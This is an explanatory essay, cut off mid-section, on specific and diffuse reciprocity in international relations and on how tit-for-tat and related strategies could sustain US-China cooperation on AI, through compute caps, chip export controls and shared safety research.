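# Specific and Diffuse Reciprocity in International AI Cooperation

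## What are specific and diffuse reciprocity?

Specific and diffuse reciprocity are two ways in which states, and sometimes companies, cooperate by returning what they receive. In specific reciprocity, each side knows what it gave and what the other owes it, and each can stop if the other stops. For example, the United States might let a chip maker sell advanced processors to China in return for China allowing the export of an agreed quantity of rare-earth minerals to American factories. The two countries' truce over chip and mineral controls works roughly this way. In diffuse reciprocity, nobody owes a particular thing by a particular date, but those who contribute expect to benefit over time from what others contribute. An AI laboratory might publish a method for testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon, which anyone may use, including rivals. This is diffuse reciprocity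 if the laboratory's staff expect to gain over the years from methods that others publish.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, and the processing capacity these supply. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through it to adjust its parameters, which are its internal numbers. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Few companies can make these chips, and governments can block shipments of them at the border far more easily than they can block the spread of ideas.

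Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as developers release better ones. A handful of companies have the money, staff and compute to build them. Most of these companies are in the United States and China, which is why so much discussion of AI cooperation focuses on those two governments.

Export controls are government limits on selling goods or services abroad. Officials typically list an item, and sellers then need a licence to ship it to some or all foreign buyers. The United States controls advanced AI chips, and China controls several minerals that manufacturers need for electronics and magnets. Because officials can issue a licence one month and withhold it the next, these controls are useful for bargaining.

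### Why states rely on reciprocity

A company whose supplier breaks a contract can go to court, and the court can seize the supplier's assets. Governments have no such court above them. In *Reciprocity in International Relations*, the American political scientist Robert Keohane (1986) started from this lack of a common government, which his field calls anarchy, and observed that governments still manage a limited amount of cooperation. Central authority cannot explain that cooperation, so the explanation must be something sovereign states can do for themselves. Reciprocity qualifies because the state that suffers a breach can punish it by withholding its own side of the exchange.

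The law of treaties reflects the same condition. *Trump, Reciprocity, and the Liberal International Order* (Peeler 2018) points out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A country that declines to sign an agreement on AI is therefore not bound by it, and the signatories can influence that country only through what they offer or withhold.

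Some scholars doubt that reciprocity is what makes states follow international rules. Peeler describes a realist view on which a dominant state bears the cost of enforcing the rules that suit it, as Britain did in the nineteenth century when it helped to police the ban on the international slave trade. For AI, one state would have to be strong enough to make every other leading developer comply, and neither the United States nor China can force the other to do so.

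### Keohane's definitions

The word "reciprocity" was ambiguous when Keohane took it up. *A Role-Theoretic Approach to International Reciprocity* (Yazidi, 2021) recounts from Keohane's article that free traders and protectionists both claimed it as their principle in American arguments over tariffs. Keohane's general definition, which Peeler quotes, covers exchanges of roughly equivalent value in which each party's actions depend on what the others did before, so that "good is returned for good and bad for bad". Its two elements are contingency, which means making one's own action depend on what the other side did, and equivalence, which is the rough equality of value between what one side gives and what the other returns.

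Keohane then divided the concept into specific and diffuse reciprocity. His abstract in *International Organization* (1986) defines specific reciprocity as "exchanges of items of equivalent value between specified partners". The fuller wording in Peeler's paper adds that the exchanges follow a strict sequence and that any obligations are clear rights and duties of particular actors. In diffuse reciprocity, the parties define equivalence less strictly, may treat their partners as a group, and follow a looser sequence. Norms of obligation matter more because no contract specifies who must do what next.

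Contingency is easiest to see in specific reciprocity, where each party responds to one partner's last act. One country lowers its tariff on an item because another has just lowered its own, or one side scraps some of its missiles because the other side did. Diffuse reciprocity is also contingent, but Keohane explains in an endnote that cooperation then depends on whether the group as a whole continues to function, not on how any particular member behaves. A laboratory that publishes its safety methods on these terms would continue if one rival kept its own methods secret, but would reconsider if secrecy became widespread.

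Equivalence causes more trouble, because states have no currency for most of what they trade. No exchange rate exists, for example, between a chip licence and a shipment of gallium. In *Who Owes Whom, How Much, and When?*, Lepgold and Shambaugh (2002) treat equivalence as a comparison of perceived values, which vary with the actor and the issue, so a government may think it gave too much in a deal that its partner also resents. Ruggie (1992), in *Multilateralism*, accordingly requires only a balance that both parties accept, rather than equality. According to *Social exchange theory*, an article on negotiation, actors who deal in precise quid pro quos misread each other less but are also less likely to explore what else their relationship might offer. In diffuse reciprocity, equivalence is, in Ruggie's account, the expectation among members of a group that their total benefits will be roughly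 even over time.

Loose timing carries a risk. Larson (1998) observes in *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* that the party that gives first may be exploited, and so has to trust the other. Partners in specific reciprocity can reduce that risk by acting on the same day or by dividing a large concession into small steps, whereas contributors to a common practice accept a gap of years between giving and receiving.

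Keohane meant diffuse reciprocity to be something self-interested states could practise, not a kind of charity. He took the distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity partly from the sociologist Peter Blau, who separated economic exchange, where the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust, from social exchange, where favours follow one another within a general pattern of obligation. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had made a similar distinction but regarded the looser kind of exchange as at least ostensibly altruistic. Keohane, by contrast, defined norms as standards of behaviour, some of which even an egoist could follow.

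The expectation of a return therefore distinguishes diffuse reciprocity from conduct that benefits the actor regardless of what others do. A laboratory might publish a safety method to attract recruits, or because an accident at a rival would damage the whole industry. It then benefits even if no one else publishes. Trade policy has the same ambiguity. Arthur Dunkel, who headed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most world trade after the Second World War, argued in 1984 that a country gains nothing economically by answering foreign barriers with its own. By that reasoning, a tariff cut is worthwhile even if other countries don't reciprocate. Keohane noted the political reply that a country may do well to delay its own cut if the delay induces others to cut theirs sooner. An outsider who sees only the tariff cut or the published paper often cannot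 tell whether the actor expected a return.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Keohane gives experiments with the prisoner's dilemma as an example of specific reciprocity, and the game shows why cooperation needs support. Each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model using more than a certain amount of compute. Each must then decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep to the cap (cooperate) or secretly exceed it (defect). The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

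| | China cooperates | China defects |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An American official might reason that cheating is better whatever China does. If China keeps to the cap, the United States gets 3 by keeping to it as well and 5 by cheating. If China cheats, the United States gets 0 by keeping to the cap and 1 by cheating. A Chinese official can reason the same way, so both countries cheat and each gets 1, although each could have had 3 if both had kept to the cap.

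The exact numbers are a convention, but their order matters. Keohane gives that order in another endnote. From best to worst, each player prefers to defect while the other cooperates, for both to cooperate, for both to defect, and to cooperate while the other defects. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition that steady cooperation must yield more than taking turns exploiting each other. These figures meet it, since taking turns would average 2.5 a round for each player and steady cooperation yields 3.

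If the game is played only once, neither side can reciprocate, because there is no later move. When it is repeated, a player who secretly cheats gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3), but then loses 2 points in every round in which the other side defects in response (1 instead of 3). In *Reciprocity in International Studies*, Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010) write that cooperation can last only if the players don't know which round is the last, care enough about later rounds, and both follow strategies that punish defection. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. The same survey reports that reciprocal strategies do very well in theory and in the laboratory, but the evidence that states use them is mixed.

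Reviewing the most influential book on the game in the same 1986 issue of *International Organization*, Joanne Gowa objected that real states are less selfish than the players and have more institutions in common, and that the model neglects each country's domestic politics. Her second point is especially relevant to AI, because companies train the models but governments sign the agreements. A ministry may want to honour a compute cap that a company under its jurisdiction would rather evade. The game's payoffs may also be wrong. A government that fears a disastrous accident more than it wants the lead would rather see both sides respect the cap than exceed it alone, so the temptation payoff of 5 would not apply to it.

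### Six exchanges in AI

Keohane had tariffs and arms control in mind. The table extends his criteria to six things that countries or laboratories exchange, or could exchange, over AI. He did not classify these items himself.

| Exchange | Partner | Item | Timing | Equivalence | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | One named government | Permission to sell stated chips | Together with the partner's step, or soon after | The two sides bargain over it | Specific |
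| Mineral exports | One named government | Permission to ship stated minerals | Together with the partner's step, or soon after | The two sides bargain over it | Specific |
| Compute caps | Named signatories | Restraint in training | Simultaneous and continuous | Same limit, though it may cost one side more | Specific |
| Incident alerts | One government or a group | Warning of an accident, theft or misuse | Whenever an incident happens | Same duty, unequal numbers of alerts | Between the two |
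| Joint model testing | Named government bodies or laboratories | Access to models, test methods, staff time | During a shared exercise | Unlike contributions, hard to compare | Between the two |
| Published safety research | Anyone | Methods, results, software | No set date | Nobody keeps accounts | Diffuse |

Governments can trade chip licences for mineral exports. Both can be counted, and a government can withhold either from one partner alone. A compute cap differs because nothing crosses a border. As in an arms agreement, each side promises restraint and must satisfy itself that the other is really holding back. At the other extreme, a laboratory that has published a safety method can no longer withhold it from a particular rival. It can only withhold future methods, which would penalise every reader alike.

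Incident alerts and joint testing fit neither form well. Lepgold and Shambaugh argue that scholars had recognised only two extremes, in which the parties either insist on both matching value and strict conditions or care about neither. They add two mixed patterns, in which the parties care about both value and timing but are content with a clear imbalance in one of them. They applied this scheme to relations between Washington and Moscow from 1947 to 1997 and found that the pattern shifted.

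Joint testing can balance the timing of contributions without clearly balancing their value. Two governments might test a frontier model in the same week, with one providing the model and the other providing specialists in biological weapons. They contribute at the same time but have no good way to compare what each contributed. A chip deal can instead balance value but not timing, as when one government grants licences now in return for minerals of agreed value delivered over two years.

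Incident alerts are hard to classify even under this scheme. Accidents are unpredictable, and a country with many large laboratories will probably have more to report than a country with few, so a rule of one alert for one alert would make no sense. The parties can instead accept the same duty to warn. A government can also make its duty depend on a particular partner's conduct, for instance by ending its own alerts after it discovers that the partner concealed a theft of model parameters. The arrangement then involves a specified partner, as in specific reciprocity, but only a loose accounting of what each side provides, as in diffuse reciprocity.

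Whether an exchange is specific or diffuse depends as much on how the parties arrange it as on what they exchange. Joint testing, for example, would be close to a simple swap if two governments agreed to open one model each for inspection on the same day.

### Bilateral or multilateral, formal or informal

In Ruggie's account, bilateralism rests on specific reciprocity, while multilateralism, where it succeeds, seems to lead its members to expect diffuse reciprocity. But he denies that the number of countries alone determines which kind of reciprocity an arrangement involves. His definition of multilateralism requires three or more states and also general principles of conduct, which apply to a whole class of actions whatever the parties' interests in a given case. From 1934 Nazi Germany, under its economics chief Hjalmar Schacht, negotiated separate trade agreements with many countries,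 fixing goods, quantities and prices in each. Even if the scheme had covered the whole world, it would still have consisted of case-by-case bargains.

GATT shows the opposite combination. Governments often negotiated tariff cuts in pairs, trading one cut for another. The most-favoured-nation rule then obliged them to extend the same cuts to every other member. The economists Bagwell and Staiger describe the resulting agreements as a web of reciprocal bilateral exchanges that this rule made multilateral. A single tariff cut could thus begin as specific reciprocity and reach third countries as diffuse reciprocity. Keohane may have meant this kind of arrangement when he wrote that neither form is a perfect formula and that some institutions, especially in trade, capture part of the benefit of each.

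In AI, too, the number of governments involved does not determine the kind of reciprocity. If the United States signed chip agreements with thirty governments, each on its own terms, all thirty agreements would be specific. Two close allies could share safety findings for decades without keeping a tally, and their relationship would be diffuse. AI talks between the United States and China are bilateral, but that alone does not show whether the two sides will trade matched concessions or pool what they know.

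Whether reciprocity is specific or diffuse does not depend on how formal it is. Peeler divides specific reciprocity into a legal and a strategic kind. Legal reciprocity consists of treaty obligations that states owe only to the other parties. Strategic reciprocity is a policy that a government can follow whatever the law requires, such as answering a breach with a breach, or continuing to comply in the hope that the other side will do so again. Two governments that announced matching limits on AI on the same day without signing anything would be practising specific reciprocity informally. The most-favoured-nation rule, which Peeler cites as an example of diffuse reciprocity, is a binding legal obligation.

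Most multilateral activity on AI so far has been relatively informal. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, builds on Ruggie's definition and finds that states have added AI to the agendas of existing organisations and created new forums for it, but still make the decisions themselves. Their international commitments are mainly soft law, meaning non-binding declarations and principles, and only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important efforts.

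## How does tit-for-tat sustain cooperation, and when does it fail?

Tit-for-tat is specific reciprocity written as a rule that a computer can follow: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's last move. It became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Theorists have since worked out fairly precisely when the rule can support cooperation and what makes it break down.

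### Axelrod's tournaments

Psychologists had tested tit-for-tat on people before Axelrod took it up. Crescenzi and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which Wilson had pairs of male students play the prisoner's dilemma against what they believed was another pair. The opponent was usually a colleague of Wilson's following one of four fixed rules. Tit-for-tat drew the most cooperation from the students. A harsher rule, which answered each defection with two, drew less, and two milder rules, which stopped retaliating after two or three rounds, drew less still.

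Experiments of this kind compared only a handful of rules, and Axelrod doubted that laboratory players saw all the subtleties of the game. He therefore invited game theorists to submit computer programs, and fourteen programs entered the first tournament. Each played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose its moves at random, and the highest average score won. The payoffs were the 5, 3, 1 and 0 points used for the compute cap above. The winner was tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport.

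After the first tournament, Axelrod published his analysis, including several rules that would have won if anyone had entered them. One was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The second tournament had 63 programs, and everyone who entered could study these results beforehand. Axelrod also stopped announcing how long a match would last, so that entrants could not program a safe defection for the final round. Tit-for-tat won again, while tit-for-two-tats came 24th. A program that defects every other round can exploit tit-for-two-tats for as long as the match lasts.

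Tit-for-tat defects only after the other side has defected, so in any one match it either ties or finishes slightly behind. It still won the tournaments because it earned close to 3 points a round with many partners, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. Axelrod concluded that a successful rule is never the first to defect, retaliates when provoked, returns to cooperation once the other side does, and does not try to beat its partner. He also thought simplicity helped, because other players could work out how the rule would respond to them.

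Axelrod's results have held up fairly well. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving program code to run on modern computers and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the repetitions, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had a different winner. A program by Otto Borufsen won another 31 per cent. It mostly plays tit-for-tat but has extra instructions for escaping from repeated retaliation.

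Tit-for-tat's results depended more on its opponents than on luck, and it does best among players who are already inclined to reciprocate. Many people who entered the second tournament had designed their programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat, and on average the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer programs to the field, tit-for-tat fell out of the top 16. Programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places, partly by exploiting weaker opponents.

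### How much the future must matter

A tournament shows how a rule performs against the other rules entered. A stricter test is whether two players who both use tit-for-tat would have any reason to switch to another rule. Crescenzi and colleagues report that Axelrod proved in 1981 that they would not, provided that they care enough about the future. One can calculate from the payoffs how much they must care.

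Game theorists label the four payoffs T for the temptation to defect alone (here 5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone (0). They write w for the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. This weight lies between 0 and 1 and is lower if the player is impatient or thinks the relationship may end. A payoff n rounds away is multiplied by wⁿ, so mutual cooperation in every round is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w).

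Suppose that China plays tit-for-tat over a compute cap and the United States considers cheating. One option is to exceed the cap in every round. The United States would get 5 once and then 1 for ever, because China would exceed the cap too. This is worth T + wP/(1 − w), and cooperation is at least as good when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

The other option is to exceed the cap in every second round. The United States would then get 5 when it cheats and 0 when it returns to the cap and China retaliates. This is worth (T + wS)/(1 − w²), and cooperation is at least as good when

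w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Only these two ways of cheating need checking. A tit-for-tat player responds only to the previous round, so if any departure from cooperation does better than cooperating, one of these two does. Tit-for-tat is therefore stable when w is at least the larger of the two values, which is 2/3 with these payoffs. The next table gives the total value of each course of action.

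| Weight on the next round (w) | Always cooperate | Always defect | Defect every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

At a weight of 0.6, a government would lose by abandoning the cap altogether but would gain by cheating every other round. The weight in Axelrod's matches was far too high for such cheating to bring a gain. He chose match lengths by assuming a 0.346 per cent chance that a match would end after each move, which corresponds to a weight of more than 0.99.

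For governments, w depends heavily on how long a round lasts. Suppose a government values next month's payoff at 0.9 of this month's. If its partner can respond every month, w is 0.9 and the condition holds comfortably. If the partner can respond only once a year, w is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 0.28. The government is just as patient, but it now gains by cheating because retaliation comes so late.

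The calculation also assumes that every round is worth the same. Suppose one round is worth m times as much as usual, perhaps because a large advance in AI seems within reach. A player who defects in that round and then resumes cooperating gains 2m points and loses 3w points in the next round. With w at 0.9, the player comes out ahead if the round is worth more than 1.35 times the usual amount. Even if the defection ended cooperation permanently, the player would lose only 18 points, which would not deter defection in a round worth more than nine times the usual amount.

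Axelrod and Keohane made a similar point about real negotiations in a 1985 article. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, Axelrod and Keohane thought four conditions helped states cooperate: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others have done, and quick feedback when others change course. They thought economic relations usually meet more of these conditions than military ones do, which would make it easier for states to cooperate over tariffs than over weapons even if the underlying game were the same.

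### What late detection does

In the basic game, each player learns the other's move at the end of the round. A government that breaks an agreement in secret may have several rounds before anyone notices. Suppose that its partner discovers the breach after k rounds and then stops cooperating for good. The cheat gets 5 in each of the k rounds and 1 in every round afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when

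w^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.5.

| Rounds before retaliation (k) | Lowest w that deters cheating | Average length of a relationship with that w, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 17.8 |

In the last column, w is only the chance that the relationship will survive another round. If a partner takes four rounds to discover a breach instead of discovering it at once, the two sides must expect to keep dealing with each other for about three times as long for cooperation to hold.

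These figures are minimums because they assume the harshest possible response, which is also why the first row requires only 0.5 while tit-for-tat requires 2/3. A partner that resumes cooperating after a round or two punishes the cheater less, so deterring cheating then requires either faster detection or a higher w. Any matched limit on AI development therefore depends heavily on how long a secret project could stay hidden.

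### What noise does

Tit-for-tat cannot allow for noise, which means errors in carrying out a move or in observing the other side's move. For example, a laboratory might exceed a compute cap because its staff miscounted, or a foreign intelligence service might mistake computing at a weather-forecasting centre for a banned training run.

Suppose the United States and China have both been keeping to a cap and an American laboratory breaks it by accident. China copies the breach in the next round, while the United States, which last saw China cooperate, returns to the cap. In the following round, the United States copies China's retaliation and China copies America's return to the cap. The two sides keep taking turns defecting, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

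Only another error can end this pattern. That error is equally likely to restore cooperation or to make both sides defect every round, and a third error will disrupt whichever state results. In the long run, the two players spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the payoff table. Each then averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

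This long-run average is the same for any small error rate, if the two sides' errors are independent. A lower rate only delays the first mistake. If each side makes a mistake in one round out of a hundred, the first comes after about 50 rounds on average. Governments that judge each other's compliance every week would probably see a mistake within a year, while two governments that meet a few times a year might never see one.

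Knight and colleagues also reran the second tournament with noise, a 1 per cent chance that any move would be reversed. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit-for-tat lost first place. Borufsen's program, with its instructions for escaping retaliation, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues say this test is a little unfair, since many entrants would have allowed for errors if Axelrod had told them to expect any. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise also reduced cooperation among people whose partner followed strict tit-for-tat.

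### Generous and contrite tit-for-tat

A tit-for-tat player does better to ignore a partner's accidental defection than to retaliate, as long as the partner also plays tit-for-tat and w is above 2/3. Retaliation starts the alternating pattern, which, by the calculation above, is worth less than steady cooperation. But a player who ignores every defection invites deliberate ones. Theorists have proposed two solutions to this problem.

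In generous tit-for-tat, a player forgives some defections at random. Let q be the share that it forgives. A partner who defects once and then cooperates gains T − R, or 2 points, and faces a loss of R − S, or 3 points, in the next round if the generous player does not forgive. The defection does not pay as long as

w(1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

If the players care about the next round almost as much as the present one (w close to 1), a player can safely forgive about one defection in three (q = 1/3). It can forgive only about one in four when w is 0.9, and none when w is 2/3. The player must choose which defections to forgive at random, or at least keep the choice secret, because a partner who knew which defections would go unpunished would choose those.

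Even this much forgiveness recovers most of the points lost to errors. When two generous players make errors 1 per cent of the time, an accidental defection leads to about three rounds of one-sided defection before one of them forgives the other. Each player averages roughly 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 under strict tit-for-tat.

Generosity can be exploited in two ways. First, too much forgiveness fails to deter defection. If a player forgives half of all defections, for example, each defection gains its partner 2 points and costs that partner only 1.5 on average. Second, a partner may defect every time, perhaps out of hostility rather than calculation. Against a player who forgives one defection in three, that partner gets about 2.3 points a round and the generous player gets about 0.7, whereas each would get 1 under strict tit-for-tat.

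Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player who has defected by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without answering it, and both sides then resume cooperation. Each error lowers each player's total score by one point, so with a 1 per cent error rate the average score is about 2.98 per round. Because the victim still punishes every defection, a partner gains nothing by defecting on purpose.

Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these approaches in tournaments with noise. They found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to noise, while contrition restores cooperation faster, and without the risk of exploitation, against players who have. Crescenzi and colleagues report that the new rules played against the 63 rules from Axelrod's second tournament. The generous version scored best with 1 per cent noise, but the contrite version scored higher than it when there was more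 noise. The contrite version also came to dominate when Wu and Axelrod let successful rules become more common over time.

Contrition depends on both sides agreeing about who defected first. The errors Wu and Axelrod studied were errors of execution, so both programs could read the same record of moves. But if Chinese analysts wrongly conclude that an American laboratory has broken the cap, China retaliates and waits for the United States to accept its punishment. The United States sees an unprovoked breach and retaliates in turn, which China takes as a second offence. Both then keep defecting because each believes the other defected first. A dishonest government could also invent a breach and defect as "punishment", taking 5 points while a contrite partner that believed the accusation accepted 0.

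In arms control and AI, errors of observation are probably the more common kind. This favours generosity, because a generous player does not need to know who was at fault. The other remedy is for both sides to consult the same evidence, so that they disagree less often about what happened.

### How people play when moves go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle noise when they choose their own strategies. Their 384 volunteers played at a Harvard laboratory in 2009 and 2010. After each round, a pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned when this happened to their own move but not to their partner's, so they couldn't be sure whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

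A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points depending on the session. When the gain was 3, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of play in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. People cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds in those sessions. In the others, where players could in theory sustain cooperation, they cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds.

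Fudenberg and colleagues found that noise made people more patient. In sessions with the highest benefit and no errors, players kept cooperating 42 per cent of the time straight after a partner's first defection. When the computer reversed one move in sixteen, they did so 77 per cent of the time. They were also more willing to resume cooperation after punishing someone (47 per cent against 19 per cent). Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. Overall cooperation was as high with this amount of noise (82 per cent) as with none (78 per cent), but it fell to 59 per cent when the computer reversed one move in eight.

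The researchers then estimated that, in the noisy sessions where cooperation was sustainable, only 6 to 9 per cent of players used strict tit-for-tat. About 60 per cent used rules that waited for a second or third defection before retaliating, such as tit-for-two-tats. These rules were also among the most profitable. When the benefit of cooperation was highest, tit-for-two-tats was worth 29.7 points a game, compared with 29.0 for strict tit-for-tat and 21.0 for permanent defection. The gap between the first two was predictably small because the games lasted only about eight rounds, too few for a cycle of retaliation to do much harm.

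Tit-for-two-tats remained open to exploitation in the laboratory, as it had been in Axelrod's second tournament. A volunteer who defected first and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than anyone did, but the advantage was only 0.2 per cent with the highest benefit, and nobody seems to have found it. A government might look harder, because it would have a staff of analysts and months to plan, whereas the volunteers took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision and earned about $22.

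FORRT's atlas entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists a successful replication by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

### Do states play tit-for-tat?

A program playing tit-for-tat has set payoffs, two possible moves and an exact record of what its opponent did, whereas a government has to judge its payoffs, its options and its rival's conduct for itself. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) examines how states might slow an arms race under such conditions. It considers how acting alone, bargaining tacitly through one's own conduct, and negotiating openly would each fare with different preferences and different kinds of uncertainty. Its illustrations are arms races of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries that did not end in war.

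Reciprocity can fail because the two sides are not in a prisoner's dilemma. In the case that Downs and colleagues called deadlock, summarised by Crescenzi and colleagues, a government would rather both sides arm than both hold back. Domestic pressure for military spending can produce such preferences. The threat of retaliation is useless against this government, because retaliation leads to an outcome it already prefers to mutual restraint. Swapping the values of R and P in the formula for permanent defection shows that cooperation would require a player to give the next round (5 − 1)/(5 − 3), or 2, times the weight of the present one. No player can do so, so patience does not help.

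Downs and colleagues thought that negotiators might still escape deadlock by linking issues. A government that would rather race than accept a compute cap might accept the cap if it came with access to foreign chips. The combined bargain could be a prisoner's dilemma even though the cap alone is not, and reciprocity could then sustain cooperation. They also warned that bad intelligence can end cooperation between governments that both want it, just as noise can between two programs.

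Other researchers have looked for reciprocity in event data, which are lists of reported government actions, such as threats, visits or trade deals, each scored for how hostile or friendly it was. A country appears to be reciprocating if its scores tend to rise after another country's rise and fall after they fall. Early studies disagreed. A table that Crescenzi and colleagues adapt from Goldstein and Freeman sorts studies of American, Soviet and Chinese behaviour into three groups of almost equal size: those that found reciprocity as a general norm, those that found it only between some states, and those that found none.

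In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman used data from 1948 to 1989 to test whether the United States, the Soviet Union and China reciprocated each other's behavior. Many earlier studies had looked only at the United States and the Soviet Union. Goldstein and Freeman found that the three powers did reciprocate and that friendly initiatives could draw friendly responses. Relations improved over the later decades, though in a pattern the book calls "two steps forward, one step back".

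Later work also found reciprocity outside the great powers. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* covers 12 pairs of states and reports two-way reciprocity in nearly all the pairs with a sustained conflict, both before and after 1991.

But governments reciprocate less exactly than programs do. Crescenzi and colleagues describe a 1995 study of the United States and China in which Goldstein found that each government mostly carried on as before and returned less than it received. Ward found in 1982 that the superpowers responded more routinely to hostile acts than to cooperative ones, and that the United States was more forgiving than the Soviet Union.

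Cooperation can survive partial retaliation. Goldstein calculated that partial retaliation deters almost as well as full retaliation when both sides value the future highly, as durable great powers tend to. The condition for generous tit-for-tat follows the same logic, since a player needs to punish less when w, the weight placed on future payoffs, is higher. A government that expects to lose office soon is harder to deter, so its partner has to retaliate in full.

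Event data, however, come from public reports, so they show how governments respond to visible acts but omit breaches that nobody discovered. They are therefore better evidence about trade measures and diplomatic gestures than about compliance with a limit on hidden work.

The end of détente, the relaxation of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s, shows how misjudgement can work on a larger scale. Axelrod and Keohane argued that détente collapsed partly because each side decided that the other was taking advantage of its restraint. Neither thought of itself as the one that had defected. The superpowers disagreed about years of conduct in many parts of the world, rather than a single misread move as two programs would, and they had no agreed list of what counted as cooperation.

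In 1988, Paul Huth reached a related conclusion about military crises. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, he argued that matching an opponent's escalation works mainly when neither side is inclined to exaggerate provocation. His statistical evidence favoured an approach he called firm-but-flexible, in which a defender refuses repeated demands but offers a compromise that the other side can reciprocate. This resembles generous tit-for-tat, except that a diplomat can explain the offer, which a program limited to making moves cannot do.

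Severe misjudgement can prevent reciprocity from starting. In the October 1985 issue of *World Politics*, Stephen Van Evera traced the First World War to six beliefs that had spread through Europe before 1914. Europeans overestimated the advantage of attacking first and the hostility of their neighbours, for example, and believed that threats would make opponents back down. He concluded that these beliefs ruled out tit-for-tat as a way to cooperate. If officials expect a rival to race regardless of what they do, they see no point in cooperating in the first round, so the rival has no cooperation to reciprocate.

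## How can cooperation last when nobody keeps exact accounts?

A player using tit-for-tat punishes the partner that defected. Contributors to a common practice often cannot do this, because they do not compare what they give with what any one partner returns. A member could therefore take the benefits for years and contribute nothing. Three mechanisms can discourage this: members may feel obliged to give something back, third parties may reward those known to help, or a general rule may give every member the same rights and duties.

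### Felt obligation

A feeling of obligation is central to what Blau called social exchange. Another sociologist, Alvin Gouldner, argued in 1960 that a norm of reciprocity exists in every society. As Yazidi summarises it, people should help, and not injure, those who have helped them. Favours rarely cancel out exactly, so people who follow this norm are nearly always in someone's debt. Gouldner thought this lasting indebtedness made social relations stable.

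Obligation can also sustain exchanges that look unequal. A note in *Reciprocity in international relations* discusses patrons who give their clients goods worth more than what the patrons get back. Social exchange theorists explain that the client makes up the difference with political deference, which the patron may later turn into material gain. According to Yazidi, Larson similarly argues that great powers do favours for smaller states and expect compensation by other means over the long run. For example, a government that gave poorer countries cheap access to compute might later expect their support in a dispute over technical standards.

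Blau refused to connect reciprocity with norms because he thought of norms as moral codes that override self-interest. As Keohane (1984) understood norms in *After Hegemony*, they need not override self-interest. A government can follow a norm because it wants others to keep following it.

Governments may not feel obliged in the way neighbours do. Keohane's notes mention the Kaluli of New Guinea, about 1,200 people who share a sense of what is proportionate in an exchange. States differ in ideology, language and custom, so Larson expected them to reciprocate mainly for future benefits. Her *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* still holds that norms and customary expectations determine what is fair when the parties have no common measure of value. Without such customs, a government that wanted to repay a favour would not know how much it owed.

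Experiments also suggest that gratitude alone does not sustain cooperation for long. In *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2016), people who received a gift in a large gift-giving game could pass one on to somebody else. Some did, but the cooperation did not last, as theory predicts. A player who keeps the gift loses nothing, because the next person in the chain cannot withhold anything in return. However, the experiment tested kindness to strangers, and people may feel a stronger duty to a group whose members they know.

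### Reputation with third parties

In indirect reciprocity, a helper receives a return from someone other than the person helped. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models this with players who meet in random pairs, where one player can help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, where b is larger than c. A player's public score rises by one point for helping and falls by one for refusing. Each player helps only partners whose score is at least as high as that player's own threshold.

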